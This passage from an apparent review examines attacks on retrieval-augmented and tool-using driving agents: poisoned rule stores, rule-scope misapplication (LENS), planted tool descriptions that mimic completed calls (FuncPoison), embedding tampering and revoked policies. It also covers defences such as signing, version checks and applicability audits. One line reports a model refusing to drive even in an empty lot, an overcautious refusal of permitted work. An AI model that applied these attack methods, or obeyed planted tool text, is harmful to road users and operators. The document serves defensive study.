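A genuine rule should be close to its own category and far from at least one other, which gives it a large spread. A planted rule that mixes vocabulary from all three categories should have a small spread. CLD-KB blocks any rule with a spread below 0.17. In the test, it blocked all 24 planted rules and none of the 60 genuine ones, and added about 7 milliseconds per mission.

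These results say little about genuine rules that the detector has not seen, because the 60 rules in the test are also the 60 it learned from. In the spread formula as published, the nearest genuine rule to a stored rule is that rule itself, at a distance of zero. A newly enacted rule would not have this advantage:

| Rule (invented distances) | Own or nearest category | Second category | Third category | Spread | Result |
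|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.10 | Blocked |
| Genuine, in the original 60 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.28 | Passed |
| Genuine, added later | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.16 | Blocked |

The support vector machine appears to have a more serious version of the same problem. It measures how alike two rules are by

$$e^{-0.1\,d^{2}}$$

where d is the distance between their rescaled embeddings. With 60 rules and embeddings of 768 numbers, the rescaling makes the average squared distance between two rules about 1,560. Their likeness is then e⁻¹⁵⁶, which is effectively zero. With the published settings, each rule therefore resembles only itself, and the detector would reject almost any rule outside the original 60, whether an attacker or a legislature wrote it. Comparing each retrieved rule with an approved list would do the same job more simply.

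CLD-KB also permanently deletes every rule it blocks. In a store of traffic law, it could delete a genuine amendment the first time the amendment is used, leaving the agent without a prohibition. An attacker would otherwise have to create that gap. Solanki and colleagues acknowledge that the detector may need retraining when rules change.

### A genuine rule applied to the wrong question

All of these defences look for text that does not belong in the store, so they cannot detect when the model applies a genuine rule outside its scope (the places, vehicles, times and situations the rule covers). Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied this failure in question answering in *Right Facts, Wrong Rule* and called it rule-scope misapplication.

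One example concerns software licences. Most Android software is under the Apache 2.0 licence, but Android's patches to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, are under GPLv2. The attacker adds two documents to the store. One states the kernel rule and correctly limits it to kernel patches. The other correctly explains how Android depends on the kernel. A model that reads both gives the right licence for the patches, but it also wrongly answers GPLv2 when asked which licence covers most Android software.

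Fan and colleagues define applicability as a relation between a rule r and a task T:

$$\text{Applicable}(r,T)\;\equiv\;\sigma(r)\text{ covers scope}(T)$$

Here σ(r) is the rule's documented scope, and scope(T) is what the question asks about. Let F be the retrieved facts and t the attacker's chosen answer. The attack relies on the fact that

$$r(F)=t\;\not\Rightarrow\;\text{Applicable}(r,T)$$

A rule can produce a definite answer from true facts even when it is the wrong rule for the question. Checking the facts or the rule itself does not reveal this error.

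The LENS (Local Evidence, Non-local Steering) attack uses language-model agents to write the documents. A planning agent picks a real rule and records its proper use, the intended misuse and the condition that would make the misuse legitimate. Other agents write two or three documents, test them on a local retriever and a stand-in model, and revise them until at least 10 of 20 answers match the attacker's. The documents must state the rule's scope openly and may not assert the wrong answer. The attacker cannot change the question or the rest of the store, and gets no feedback from the target models.

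Across 4,000 attempts on four question-answering datasets, three target models gave the attacker's answer 47.1% of the time, counting attempts that produced no usable documents as failures. The rate was 48.7% for rules that anyone could check against an outside source, the group most like published law. It fell to 36.1% on a separate sample of 240 attempts, where success also required independent auditors to confirm that the documents were accurate and the rule did not apply. PoisonedRAG, which uses plain falsehoods, reached 67.3% in the same test, but plain falsehoods are easier to refute.

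To separate the effect of the documents themselves from the effect of how the models used them, Fan and colleagues paired each of 240 attacked questions with a second question to which the same rule does apply. The models received identical documents for both questions.

| Text given to the model | Attacker's answer, outside the scope | Correct, outside the scope | Correct, within the scope |
|---|---|---|---|
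| Sufficient clean evidence | 1.2% | 92.7% | 91.8% |
| Neutral text of similar length | 1.9% | 90.6% | 89.9% |
| LENS documents | 70.8% | 23.1% | 84.7% |

A filter that checks only the documents must make the same decision for both questions. Letting the documents through allows the 70.8% error rate, but blocking them also removes a rule that the second question may need. In this experiment the loss might have been small, because the models did slightly better on that question with clean evidence than with the LENS documents. In a store of traffic law, blocking the only provision on a subject could leave the agent without any rule on that subject.

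The models could often recognise the mistake. In 76.2% of the cases where a model had given the attacker's answer, it identified the rule as inapplicable when Fan and colleagues asked it directly. Accuracy on these direct questions, averaged over applicable and inapplicable rules, was 82% to 85%, so the models were not simply rejecting every rule. But a direct question helps the model by picking out the rule and raising the issue of scope, which it must do unprompted in ordinary answering.

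The wording of the rule also affected the error rate. Stating the rule's scope more clearly, without changing the facts, lowered the rate from 70.8% to 22.6%, even though the scope was already visible to the model in 95.4% of cases. With general reminders to consider scope, or other extra checks with similar overhead, the error rate was between 48.6% and 61.9%.

### Judging a rule and enforcing the judgement

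Fan and colleagues turned the direct question into a defence called the applicability audit, which calls the model twice. In the first call, the model identifies what the question requires, lists the candidate rules with their stated scopes, and judges whether each applies, citing the supporting text. In the second, it receives these verdicts and an instruction to use only the rules that apply. The documents stay in the store for other questions.

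They compared the audit with other checks that had the same information and limits on cost.

| Check before answering | Attacker's answer | Correct on legitimate questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 85.1% |
| Screening individual passages | 67.6% | 82.9% |
| Checking the facts | 65.1% | 81.6% |
| General second look | 61.9% | 83.3% |
| Judging the documents as a set | 40.1% | 76.1% |
| Checking alignment with the task | 31.2% | 79.5% |
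| Applicability audit | 16.4% | 82.1% |

Fact-checking barely helped, as expected when the facts are true. The audit used about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) per question, compared with 2,900 for a single unchecked answer.

When the model judged applicability but nothing constrained its final answer, it still gave the attacker's chosen answer 52.7% of the time. Most of the benefit therefore came from making the answer follow the judgement. Even the full audit enforces this only through an instruction in the second prompt. When Fan and colleagues replaced the model's judgements with auditors' correct ones, errors fell to 5.4%, and the remaining errors presumably occurred because the model sometimes disregarded the instruction.

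The audit also comes with a conditional guarantee. If the system records every use of a rule with its correct scope, never approves an inapplicable use and builds its answer only from approved uses, no misapplied rule can contribute to the answer. An attacker therefore has to break one of these conditions. The adaptive version of LENS tries to do this by targeting the steps that identify the task, match rules to their scopes and enforce the verdict. On a separate set of 1,000 attempts, it raised the error rate under the audit from 12.1% to 24.1%. Both figures come from attackers with the same enlarged budget, so the increase reflects the change of strategy. In the failures that auditors examined, the first error lay in extracting or matching the rule in 26% of cases, judging it in 24%, enforcing the verdict in 22% and identifying the task in 19%.

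### From question answering to traffic law

None of Fan and colleagues' models drove a vehicle, and their attacker had advantages that someone attacking a driving agent would not have. LENS builds documents for one fixed question, whereas DriveReg generates a new query for every scene. DriveReg also has the model discard rules that do not apply before judging whether a particular action breaks a particular rule. This task is closer to the direct question, on which the models did well, than to open-ended answering.

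That filtering step may still be weaker than it looks, because it happens in the same chain of reasoning as the verdict, and a rejected rule stays in the model's context. The 52.7% result gives reason to doubt that the model's later output will always be consistent with a correct judgement. A designer could have ordinary software delete the rejected rules before a second model call judges the actions.

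The filter also checks whether a rule suits the scene and the manoeuvre, but it has no separate test of jurisdiction. Cai and colleagues adapt DriveReg to a new city by replacing the whole set of documents. If a Boston provision on turning right at a red light remained in the Singapore set, it would still fit both the scene and the manoeuvre. This could happen without an attacker, through a careless update or because a fleet keeps several cities' laws together.

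Evidence from driving images is less alarming, but the error tested is milder. Ma, Xiao and Jiang (2026), in *GeoDrive-Bench*, wrote 5,053 multiple-choice questions about road scenes in six countries, whose answers depend on local rules or conventions. They gave small open models the relevant rule, no rule, or a random rule from another section of the same country's handbook.

| Model | No rule | No rule, reasoning in steps | Relevant rule | Random other rule |
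|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 58.8% | 50.5% | 77.7% | 57.8% |
| InternVL3-8B | 61.0% | 57.4% | 77.2% | 57.0% |
| Gemma3-12B | 60.1% | 58.5% | 72.2% | 57.3% |

The last column averages the published scores for four types of question, weighted by the number of questions of each type. Models given a wrong rule did about as well as those that reasoned in steps without any rule, and Qwen3-VL-8B did better with a wrong rule. Most of the drop in accuracy that Ma and colleagues stress when a wrong rule replaces the right one therefore comes from losing the right rule, as in the missing-prohibition and crowding-out failures, and little of it from being misled by the wrong one.

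A random rule is usually irrelevant, and Fan and colleagues' neutral text was also almost harmless. The dangerous rules are those that nearly fit, such as another country's rule on turning at a red light. *GeoDrive-Bench* did not test such rules.

Ma and colleagues also gave the models the country's entire handbook. This would prevent the relevant rule from being crowded out, because every rule reaches the model. InternVL3-8B answered planning questions as well with the handbook as with the single relevant rule, but Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell from 83% with the single rule to 51% with the handbook.

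Another option is to train the rules into the model. After this training, InternVL3-8B lost 4 points on questions about regional rules when given a wrong rule, compared with 21 points before. Ma and colleagues trained and tested the model on the same questions, though without showing it the answers, so the benefit may be smaller on unfamiliar questions. An operator would also have to retrain the model whenever the law changed, which a retrieval store is meant to avoid.

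Questions about traffic law have one advantage over those in Fan and colleagues' study because a car can detect its location. *DriveCombo* (2026), a test of reasoning about combinations of traffic rules, names the jurisdiction in every question, and a driving agent could do the same in every query. A rule's other conditions, such as those in Singapore's exception for turning right on red, are harder to establish.

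| Condition | What could settle it |
|---|---|
| The car is in Singapore | Satellite positioning |
| A sign allows the turn on red | Camera or current map |
| The lane allows a right turn | Camera or current map |
| The car has stopped at the line | Wheel sensors and camera |
| No red arrow prohibits the turn | Camera |
| The car can give way to pedestrians and other traffic | Cameras and other sensors |

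If each entry is correctly labeled with its jurisdiction, ordinary software can check the first condition and discard Boston's rule before it reaches the agent. The other conditions depend largely on what the car perceives. Fan and colleagues' audit received its questions as text, but a driving agent has to work out the situation from images, and even perfect reasoning about a red arrow doesn't help if the camera misses the arrow.

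A rule's scope can also shrink while its wording stays the same. Singapore's rules let a driver turn right on a plain green light after giving way to oncoming traffic. According to the Land Transport Authority's *Red-Amber-Green arrows enhance road safety* (2024), the authority has been replacing these discretionary turns since 2018 with signals that allow a right turn only on a green arrow. The older rule is still law, but it no longer applies at the junctions the authority has converted.

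## How corrupted text spreads through the agent to the planned path

Agent-Driver's planner works only from text it receives from other modules, which includes a description of the scene, a similar past experience and a list of hazards. An error in the description can therefore spread to every later step.

Suppose a van is parked 20 metres ahead and a corrupted function reports that the lane is clear. The memory module retrieves an earlier drive on a clear road, in which the human driver kept a steady speed. The reasoning module finds no hazard in the description and recommends continuing. The planner receives three pieces of text that agree, and nothing in its input shows that all three depend on one false report.

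A later module usually has no means of checking such a report. Mao and colleagues gave Agent-Driver's language model the output of the perception functions but no camera images. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) give an office example in which one agent extracts the wrong user ID from a conversation and the next looks up that person's accounts, assuming the ID is right. They argue that dividing a task between agents removes a single agent's chance to check its own work. Both the example and the argument come from a catalogue of threats rather than an experiment.

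*Poisoned Playbooks* (2026) supports this with experiments on agents that look for software vulnerabilities. Whether an agent adopted a false claim depended strongly on the evidence it had against the claim. The agents rejected false claims about well-documented vulnerabilities, but consistently adopted false claims about recent ones when only running the software could refute them. A text-only planner is in a similar position when it reads that a lane is clear, because only the sensors could show otherwise.

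### How FuncPoison changes the choice of tool

FuncPoison is the most detailed experiment on this kind of spread in driving agents. In it, Long and Li corrupted the function library, the shared list of software tools that an agent can call, for example to get the positions of nearby objects. Each tool has a name and a short description. The system shows the list to the language model, which writes a structured request naming one tool and its inputs. Ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input.

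The library, like a retrieval store, influences the agent through text that the agent trusts. But the model reads every description on the list, so a planted description reaches it without having to rank highly in a similarity search.

Long and Li's attacker cannot see the model's parameters or its standing instructions, and can only add functions to the library or alter descriptions, perhaps through a compromised software supplier. They present this as limited access, but the planted function also returns false results, so the attacker must control code that the vehicle runs. That is much more access than editing a traffic rule requires. The misleading description matters when the attacker can add a tool but cannot change the trusted ones, because an attacker who could rewrite the existing detection functions would not need it.

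The planted description contains text formatted like a completed request for the planted tool. Language models trained to follow instructions tend to copy the format of examples, so the model treats the description as a demonstration and repeats the request. Long and Li compared three kinds of description on Agent-Driver.

| Description | How often the model called the function | Attack success, 3-metre threshold |
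|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18.3% | 15.5% |
| Misleading claim about the traffic | 34.5% | 32.8% |
| Imitation of a completed request | 98% | 86.3% |

The wording clearly changes which tool the model chooses. It is less clear how much of the damage depends on the wording, because the 15.5% in the first row equals the rate with no attack, so the function in that row was presumably harmless. The last row implies that the malicious function spoiled about 88% of the paths it touched. At that rate, a malicious function with an ordinary description would have produced a success rate of about 29%.

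### From the tool to the planner

Long and Li treat Agent-Driver as four agents, which handle perception, memory, reasoning and planning. Only the perception agent calls functions. It sends its output directly to the planning agent and to the memory agent. The reasoning agent combines the perception and memory results and passes its conclusion to the planning agent.

Long and Li also tested a system based on AgentThink. In *AgentThink*, Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a single image-reading model to call tools when its own knowledge was insufficient, and scored it mainly on questions about driving scenes. Long and Li split this design into pairs of agents, in which one reasons and the other calls a function, and each result feeds the next round of reasoning. Their figures therefore come from a rebuilt system, and the original model might resist a false report better because it sees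 the images itself.

Both tests were open-loop and used nuScenes recordings. They used the success criterion from Long and Li's test of AgentPoison, under which an attack succeeds if the path strays beyond the threshold at any moment or leads to a collision. Even a momentary deviation beyond the threshold therefore counts as a full success, whereas AgentPoison's original measure is an average over three seconds.

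| Attack | What it corrupts | Agent-Driver, 3 m / 6 m | AgentThink, 3 m / 6 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 15.5% / 2.5% | 16.3% / 2.4% |
| AutoDAN | Instructions around the prompt | 55.6% / 17.3% | 45.4% / 13.6% |
| BadChain | Steps in the model's reasoning | 43.2% / 23.4% | 50.3% / 24.1% |
| Corpus poisoning | Training data | 56.8% / 20.7% | 60.7% / 26.9% |
| AgentPoison | Stored experiences | 80.6% / 50.6% | Not reported |
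| FuncPoison | Function library | 86.3% / 82.3% | 84.2% / 79.5% |

FuncPoison raised the average path error from 1.46 to 10.52 metres on Agent-Driver and from 1.57 to 9.86 metres on AgentThink. A car travelling at a constant speed about 19 km/h too fast or too slow would produce the 10.52-metre error, which is averaged over one, two and three seconds. The measure cannot distinguish between driving too fast, driving too slow and swerving.

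At three metres FuncPoison does only slightly better than AgentPoison, but at six metres it does much better. A likely reason is that a planted experience leaves the description of the current scene intact, while a false perception result corrupts it. The attackers also have different capabilities, since AgentPoison's cannot make a function return false data.

Long and Li then varied how the false output reached the planner in Agent-Driver. When it went directly to the planner, the attack succeeded more often at low thresholds, but much less often beyond 10 metres. When it passed through the memory agent, or through both memory and reasoning, the success rate stayed at around 30% to 40% even at thresholds above 20 metres. These are very large errors, since a car would have to make an emergency stop from about 29 km/h to fall 20 metres behind a human driver travelling at a steady speed within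 three seconds.

Long and Li suggest that the intermediate agents strengthen the false output by reinterpreting it. The result fits that explanation, but they compared only the final paths. To confirm the explanation, they would have to compare each agent's output with and without the attack.

### The claim of more than 86% success under defences

With no defence, FuncPoison succeeded 86.3% of the time on Agent-Driver at the three-metre threshold, and less often on AgentThink. Long and Li then tested eight defences one at a time on Agent-Driver. Success ranged from 78.7% to 86.3%, and only rewording the prompt left it above 86%. These results do not support their statement that the attack succeeds more than 86% of the time even under strong defences.

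Prompt guidance that restricts the model's behaviour reduced the attack's success rate the most, to 78.7%, followed by safety instructions to the agents, at 79.0%. Marking tool outputs so that the model would not confuse them with instructions reduced it only to 84.3%, although Long and Li call this the strongest defence in their discussion. When the false output passed through the intermediate agents, combining the markings with the safety instructions still left the success rate above 50% at thresholds up to 15 metres.

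FuncPoison is therefore robust to these eight defences, even though the headline figure is too high. One reason is that several of them guard the user's prompt, which FuncPoison does not alter. None of them inspected the function library or compared a function's result with a separate sensor reading.

### Path deviation, collisions and rule violations

*GPT-Driver* (2023) gives the usual nuScenes definitions of the first two measures. Path deviation is the distance between each planned point and the human driver's position at that time, so a different but equally safe path also raises it. For the collision rate, the evaluator places a box the size of the car at each planned point and checks whether the box overlaps the recorded position of another object.

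Agent-Driver plans one point every half second, so a collision rate computed only at these points can miss collisions between them. At 54 km/h, a car 4.5 metres long travels 7.5 metres from one point to the next, which leaves an unchecked gap of 3 metres where a pedestrian could be standing.

Rule violations need a separate measure that compares the manoeuvre with the law, as DriveReg's compliance label does. An illegal turn on red at an empty junction does not raise the collision rate, and it does not raise the deviation either if the human driver in the recording made the same turn on green. Long and Li do not report rule violations, so their results provide little evidence about attacks meant to cause an illegal manoeuvre.

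In this invented example, a human driver passes a cyclist on the right with 1.5 metres of clearance, where local law requires at least 1 metre. The road is otherwise empty and has a clear, paved shoulder to the right where driving is legal.

| Scene and planned path | Deviation | Gap to cyclist | Collision | Rule broken | Success at 3 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road, 2 m further right | 2 m | No cyclist | No | No | No |
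| Cyclist, 2 m further right | 2 m | None, overlaps by 0.5 m | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyclist, 1.2 m further right | 1.2 m | 0.3 m | No | Yes | No |
| Cyclist, same line but 4 m further back | 4 m | 1.5 m | No | No | Yes |

The same two-metre deviation is harmless in the first row but makes the car hit the cyclist in the second. The criterion classifies the second case as a successful attack only because it also counts collisions. It excludes the dangerously close pass in the third row but includes the slightly slower car in the last row.

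Most of FuncPoison's successes need this closer look. The attack raised the collision rate on Agent-Driver about eighteenfold, from 0.25% to 4.58%, but at least 81.7% of the attacked paths strayed more than three metres without hitting anything. Some of those paths would be dangerous in traffic that could react, and others would only delay the car.

### What happens after the first wrong plan

On the road, a driving agent plans again every moment or so, and each plan starts from wherever the previous one took the car. A simple model shows why this matters. Let x_n be the car's distance from a safe path after n planning steps, e the error that corrupted text adds at each step, and r the share of the earlier error that remains after the agent responds to it:

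$$x_{n+1}=r\,x_n+e$$

With e = 0.5 metres and r = 0.5, the agent keeps correcting itself and the error levels off at 1 metre. With r = 1.2, perhaps because the unusual position leads to a worse description of the scene, the error reaches almost 5 metres after six steps. An open-loop test puts the car back at the human driver's position before every plan, so it can measure e but not r, which determines whether the car recovers or the error escalates. The recorded road users also cannot react to the car.

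Open-loop test scores can mislead even without an attacker. *Driving on Memory* (2026) compared a camera-based planner with two that had no cameras. The gap between the camera-based planner and the other two grew substantially in a closed-loop test over the same short horizon, where the planners could not rely on the car's recorded state after the first step.

*Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) showed that a car may not follow a corrupted plan. The researchers placed optimised image patches in the CARLA simulator and attacked three conventional driving agents in closed-loop tests. Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three. Patches designed to steer it changed the predicted direction of two agents, TCP and NEAT, but their controllers and GPS-based rules kept the car on course. When the researchers switched off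 TCP's rules, the same attack made the car leave its lane. The steering attacks would have counted as successes in an open-loop test that scored only the predicted path.

False information about other vehicles can also affect braking. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) tested corrupted position data shared between vehicles, again in CARLA and without a language model. Data that falsely placed a neighbouring vehicle in the car's lane caused unnecessary braking on 9 of 12 clear roads, with an average speed reduction of 11.7 km/h. Data that falsely placed a stopped vehicle outside the lane suppressed braking. In the worst case, the car was still travelling at 22 km/h when it was 0.1 seconds, or about 60 centimetres, from impact. FuncPoison's false perception results could plausibly have similar effects, though Long and Li did not test this.

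Jia and Li found that retrieved experiences, stored as text, can change how an agent drives over a whole run. In one of their closed-loop tests, the car ahead taps its brakes twice and then brakes hard. The agent crashed every time with one set of stored drives, while with another it avoided crashing but drove so cautiously that it ran out of time in every run. Neither set contained planted text. The effect of memory also depended on how often the agent made decisions. In small exploratory tests, the same type of memory raised the collision-free rate by 40 percentage points when the agent decided every two seconds, but lowered it by 30 points when it decided three times a second. An attack measured at one decision rate could therefore have a different effect at another.

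Among published work, Feng and colleagues came closest to a closed-loop test of retrieval poisoning on a driving agent when they ran AgentPoison on newer models. Their test may have bypassed the search, and its success rate for unsafe control does not show whether the car recovered afterwards. Jiao and colleagues used scenes from Highway-env, which supports closed-loop driving, but they scored individual lane choices and needed a tampered model. Neither group traced a planted entry from the search through several rounds of planning and the reactions of other traffic.

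*MemoryDojo* (2026) measures these stages separately in general tool-using agents. It records whether false text enters the memory, whether the agent retrieves it during a later task, and whether it affects that task. It also separates retrievals caused by text that persisted from those caused by text that had spread. A driving version could also record what the car did next. This matters most for agents like DiLu that save their own decisions and could store the consequences of one false report.

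*DrivingBench* (2026) already provides a real-car set-up for such a test. It connects general-purpose models to a Toyota Corolla through software tools and lets them keep memories between drives, so it has both kinds of text that these attacks corrupt. It measures driving ability rather than resistance to attack. GPT-6 Astra at first refused to drive even in an empty parking lot, so a poisoning test with this set-up would have to distinguish stops caused by an attacker from the model's own refusals to drive.

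## Controlling what enters the store

An operator can block several of the attacks described so far by controlling who may write to the retrieval store and what information each entry must carry. Most of these controls come from software distribution, where companies have long used them to protect updates, but retrieval systems lag behind. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how to govern AI systems in use, examined four vendors' services and found that none provided cryptographic proof of where the documents in a retrieval store came from.

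### From a new traffic rule to an entry in the car

Suppose a city bans right turns on red at one junction from 1 March. The operator's server downloads the ban over a connection that authenticates the city's website. An editor turns the ban into a store entry labelled with its source, jurisdiction, start date and version number. A second editor checks the entry against the published ban and approves it.

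The operator then signs the entry. Software computes a hash, a short value that changes if anyone alters a single character, and uses a private key to produce a signature from it. Each car checks the signature with the matching public key and rejects any entry that fails. The signature has to cover the labels as well as the text, because otherwise an attacker could relabel a Boston rule as Singapore's without invalidating the signature.

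The car also stores the highest version number it has accepted and rejects any file with a lower one. Without this check, an attacker could remove the new ban by resending last year's file, which still has a valid signature. To undo a bad release, the operator republishes the old content under a higher number.

When the car is driving, ordinary software narrows the store before the similarity search begins. For a store S, a car in jurisdiction j at time t may use only the entries

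$$S(j,t)=\{e\in S:\ \text{jurisdiction}(e)=j,\ \ \text{start}(e)\le t<\text{end}(e)\}$$

If the system filters rules by their labelled location before ranking them, a Boston rule misfiled among Singapore's is kept out of the results. End dates need more care. A speed limit for roadworks should expire automatically, but if a permanent ban expires because the car missed an update, the agent loses a prohibition just as if an attacker had deleted it.

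Law and preferences belong in separate stores, with separate write permissions and separate places in the model's input. A passenger's phone app can then add any number of preferences without pushing a statute out of the results. DriveReg instead ranks binding law and driving norms together, so they compete for the same five places.

A log records every write to the store and every retrieval from it. If each log record includes a hash of the one before it, an auditor who has kept a copy of the latest hash can detect any later change to the older records. *Beyond Training* notes that ordinary retrieval logs lack this protection, and that the model generates the citations in them.

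| Control | What it stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticated source | A forged data feed or fake update server | A false rule from a genuine supplier that an attacker has breached |
| Signature on text and labels | Changes made between the signer and the car | A false entry that the signer approved |
| Version number | An old signed file sent again | A false entry in a new version |
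| Jurisdiction and dates | A genuine rule from another place or period | A local rule that the model applies to the wrong situation |
| Second reviewer | A false rule from one dishonest or careless editor | AgentPoison's genuine stops, which look correct one at a time |
| Separate stores | Preferences that pose as law or crowd it out | A false preference, such as the remark about minor faults that Eslami and Yu planted |
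| Log | Nothing directly, but it helps trace an attack and the trips it affected | Any attack, until someone reads the log |
| Rollback | Further harm from a known bad entry | Copies and lessons that the agent has already saved |

### What a signature leaves open

A signature shows that the holder of a key approved some data and that nobody has changed it since. *Beyond the Document* (2026) makes the general point that a signature authenticates a statement without showing that its facts are correct. A clerk who types a speed limit of 50 instead of 30 produces a validly signed error, and anyone who later corrects it invalidates the signature.

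A signed file can also mislead when all its sentences are true. Computing embeddings is slow on a small computer, so a publisher may send them with the text. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Signed but Steerable*, studied an attacker inside the publisher who alters the embeddings but not the text. The retriever compares embeddings, so it can return an irrelevant passage instead of the right one, while a reviewer who reads the text finds nothing wrong.

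The car could recompute each embedding from the text and reject any that differ too much. Some difference is normal, because processors round numbers differently and compressed models are less precise. That tolerance gives the attacker room. If the right entry lies at an angle θ_g from the query and its nearest competitor at θ_c, an attacker who can turn the competitor's embedding by an angle α puts it first whenever

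$$\theta_c-\theta_g<\alpha$$

In the crosswalk example from the first section, the crosswalk rule is 16.3° from the query and the red-light rule is 53.1° from it, so the attacker would need to turn the red-light embedding by more than 36.9°. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis found much smaller margins on a set of Wikipedia questions, with medians of 5.2° and 7.4° for two encoders. A check that accepted differences of up to 2.6° left 25% and 17% of queries open to the attack. With a tolerance of 25.3°, wide enough to accept nearly all the honest output of a compressed encoder, the attack could succeed on at least 98%. These percentages cover only queries for which the right passage originally ranked first, and they apply only if the attacker knows the query.

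Another attack targeted a question-answering system that ran a local language model on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer. An altered embedding caused the system to retrieve a note stating that the collection did not contain the answer. At the wider tolerance, correct answers fell from 75% to 39%.

The simplest remedy is for the device to compute its own embeddings and discard the publisher's. Computing them for 1,745 passages took 73 seconds. At the same rate, a store as large as Agent-Driver's would take about 16 minutes, which could be done while the car is parked. Both researchers work for a company that sells software in this area, but the remedy needs no special product.

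### Review before admission

The same study tested update controls much like those above. Several editors had to approve any change or deletion, but a single key could add new text. Together, the signature, hash, version, approval, revocation and log checks rejected all 12 attacks that broke the update rules, such as unauthorised changes.

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested automated content review by using a small language model to detect updates that contradicted the existing text. It scored 0.18 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, because it tended to classify a near-copy with one changed fact as consistent with the original. Changing only the speed limit in a traffic rule would produce such a near-copy. A method that looked for near-copies scored 0.998, but an attacker could evade it by rewriting the whole passage.

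A larger model would probably do better, but it would still need information about which version was true. An editor can check published law against the official text, but driving experiences have no such reference, so reviewers have to look for patterns across entries, such as AgentPoison's planted stops.

### Old rules that stay in the store

Many stores keep replaced entries for audit and mark them as revoked. The mark protects the agent only if the search excludes marked entries. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested this in five memory systems for general-purpose agents, using office policies rather than traffic rules. Each store received an old policy that allowed a harmful action and a new one that forbade it.

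Two systems returned both policies, one by default and the other when the researchers switched off its filter for expired records. The revoked policy ranked first in every scenario, possibly because its wording was more absolute. Across nine models, including GPT-5.5, agents took the harmful action in 43.1% of trials.

| Defence | Harmful action |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| Instruction to ignore replaced policies | 37.2% |
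| Check on the chosen action | 18.1% |
| Filter that removes revoked entries before the model reads them | 0% |

The instruction helped little because the text given to the model did not show which policy was out of date. A check on origin would have passed the old policy too, since the organisation had written it. A driving agent would face a similar problem if it retrieved the rule about discretionary right turns for a Singapore junction that has since gained a green arrow. The operator has to record the change for that junction, and the software has to apply the record at every search.

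Automatically inferring which of two rules is newer can make an agent less safe. Shen and colleagues built a guard that withholds the older of two conflicting entries. An early version used the search ranking to guess which entry was older. On a store without dates, it withheld the current policy and kept the revoked one, which raised the rate of harmful actions from 0% to 100%. The later version keeps both entries and reports the conflict when it has no dates.

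Rollback is also harder once an agent has acted on a bad entry. In a further test, agents that had followed a revoked policy saved their decisions as new, current records. The filter still removed the old policy, but when the system stored those decisions directly, later agents took the harmful action in 72% to 83% of runs. When the memory system processed the decisions in its usual way, it discarded most of them, and the rate was 8% to 13%.

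An operator needs to know which later entries came from a bad one. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) proposes a signed memory entry that records the user's request, the planning step and the tool call that produced it, so that software can quarantine entries with a broken history or from a compromised session. For an agent like DiLu, the history would also have to list the retrieved memories that informed each saved decision. The operator could then remove a planted experience along with everything the agent had learned from it.

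### MILD: labelled rules and a shared check

*MILD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with several of these labels. The system assists the driver of a partly automated car by suggesting a driving mode, a following distance, a warning or a change to the heating or lighting. It gives no steering, throttle or brake commands, so a bad entry would affect the car less directly than in Agent-Driver.

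Its versioned constraint store holds short passages on local traffic rules, the vehicle's limits and the driver's preferences. Each passage has labels for its source category, jurisdiction, vehicle configuration and clause number. The search query includes the jurisdiction, the driver's sensitivities and the hazards in the scene, and the retriever ranks passages by cosine similarity. Naming the jurisdiction in the query should raise the rank of local rules, but excluding rules from other jurisdictions requires a filter like S(j,t).

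The language model receives a summary of the retrieved passages and must list the clauses it consulted and cite evidence for each suggestion. A set of validators then scores the result. The most serious violation sets a severity L, which is 4 for traffic law, 3 for vehicle limits, 2 for driver preferences, 1 for a conflict with the observed scene and 0 if there is none. C is the number of checks that the suggestion fails. The core score is

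$$s_{\text{core}}=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{L}{4}-0.1\min(C,10)\right)$$

This makes up 0.5 of the total score. Another 0.3 depends on whether the cited evidence appears in the scene description or the retrieved text, and 0.2 depends on the format. The validators choose the better of two candidate suggestions during training and can also screen suggestions in the car.

According to the paper, the validators check compliance "against the same retrieved constraints" that shaped the suggestion, so a false entry can corrupt both the suggestion and the check. Suppose someone plants a false traffic law that requires cars to stay within one second of the vehicle ahead. One candidate suggests a safe gap of two seconds, the other suggests one second, and both get full marks for evidence and format. The safe suggestion breaks the planted law, so its core score is 0 and its total is 0.5. The dangerous one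 scores 1.0. Even if a validator flags one second as too close for the traffic in view, the dangerous suggestion loses only 0.175 and still wins with 0.825.

A false rule in the training data could do lasting damage, because deleting it afterwards would not remove what the model had learned from it. Training also gives more weight to pairs with a large difference in score, and a supposed breach of the law produces a large difference.

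Wang and colleagues tested MILD on recorded data. Training the Qwen3-based version with the validators lowered the average severity of violations from 1.92 to 0.54 on a dataset that paired driver and road recordings from different sources. The validators' scores also correlated closely with those of human auditors (0.87). But the auditors judged violations by the same retrieved constraints, so the correlation doesn't show whether the constraints were true.

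Evidence from Shen and colleagues suggests that having a second agent read the same store adds little protection. They gave one agent a task and asked a second, the reviewer, in a separately worded question, which action the policy required. The first agent chose the harmful action in 43.7% of runs, and in those runs the reviewer also chose it 96.3% of the time. Some of this agreement arose because certain scenarios misled almost every agent, and some because the reviewer could read the first agent's saved decision. Without access to that decision, the reviewer still matched the first agent's harmful choice 81.7% of the time. When revoked entries were filtered out for both agents, neither chose the harmful action.

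A better design would give MILD's validators a separate copy of the law, obtained directly from the authority that publishes it. An attacker would then have to alter both this copy and the agent's store, although an error by the authority would still appear in both.

### Official machine-readable traffic rules

Britain's digital traffic regulation orders (D-TROs) could supply such a copy for some rules. A traffic regulation order is the legal document behind a local speed limit, parking restriction or one-way street. The Department for Transport's *Digital traffic regulation orders D-TRO service* (2025) describes a central collection of machine-readable orders, free to anyone who registers, and lists connected and automated vehicles among its intended uses.

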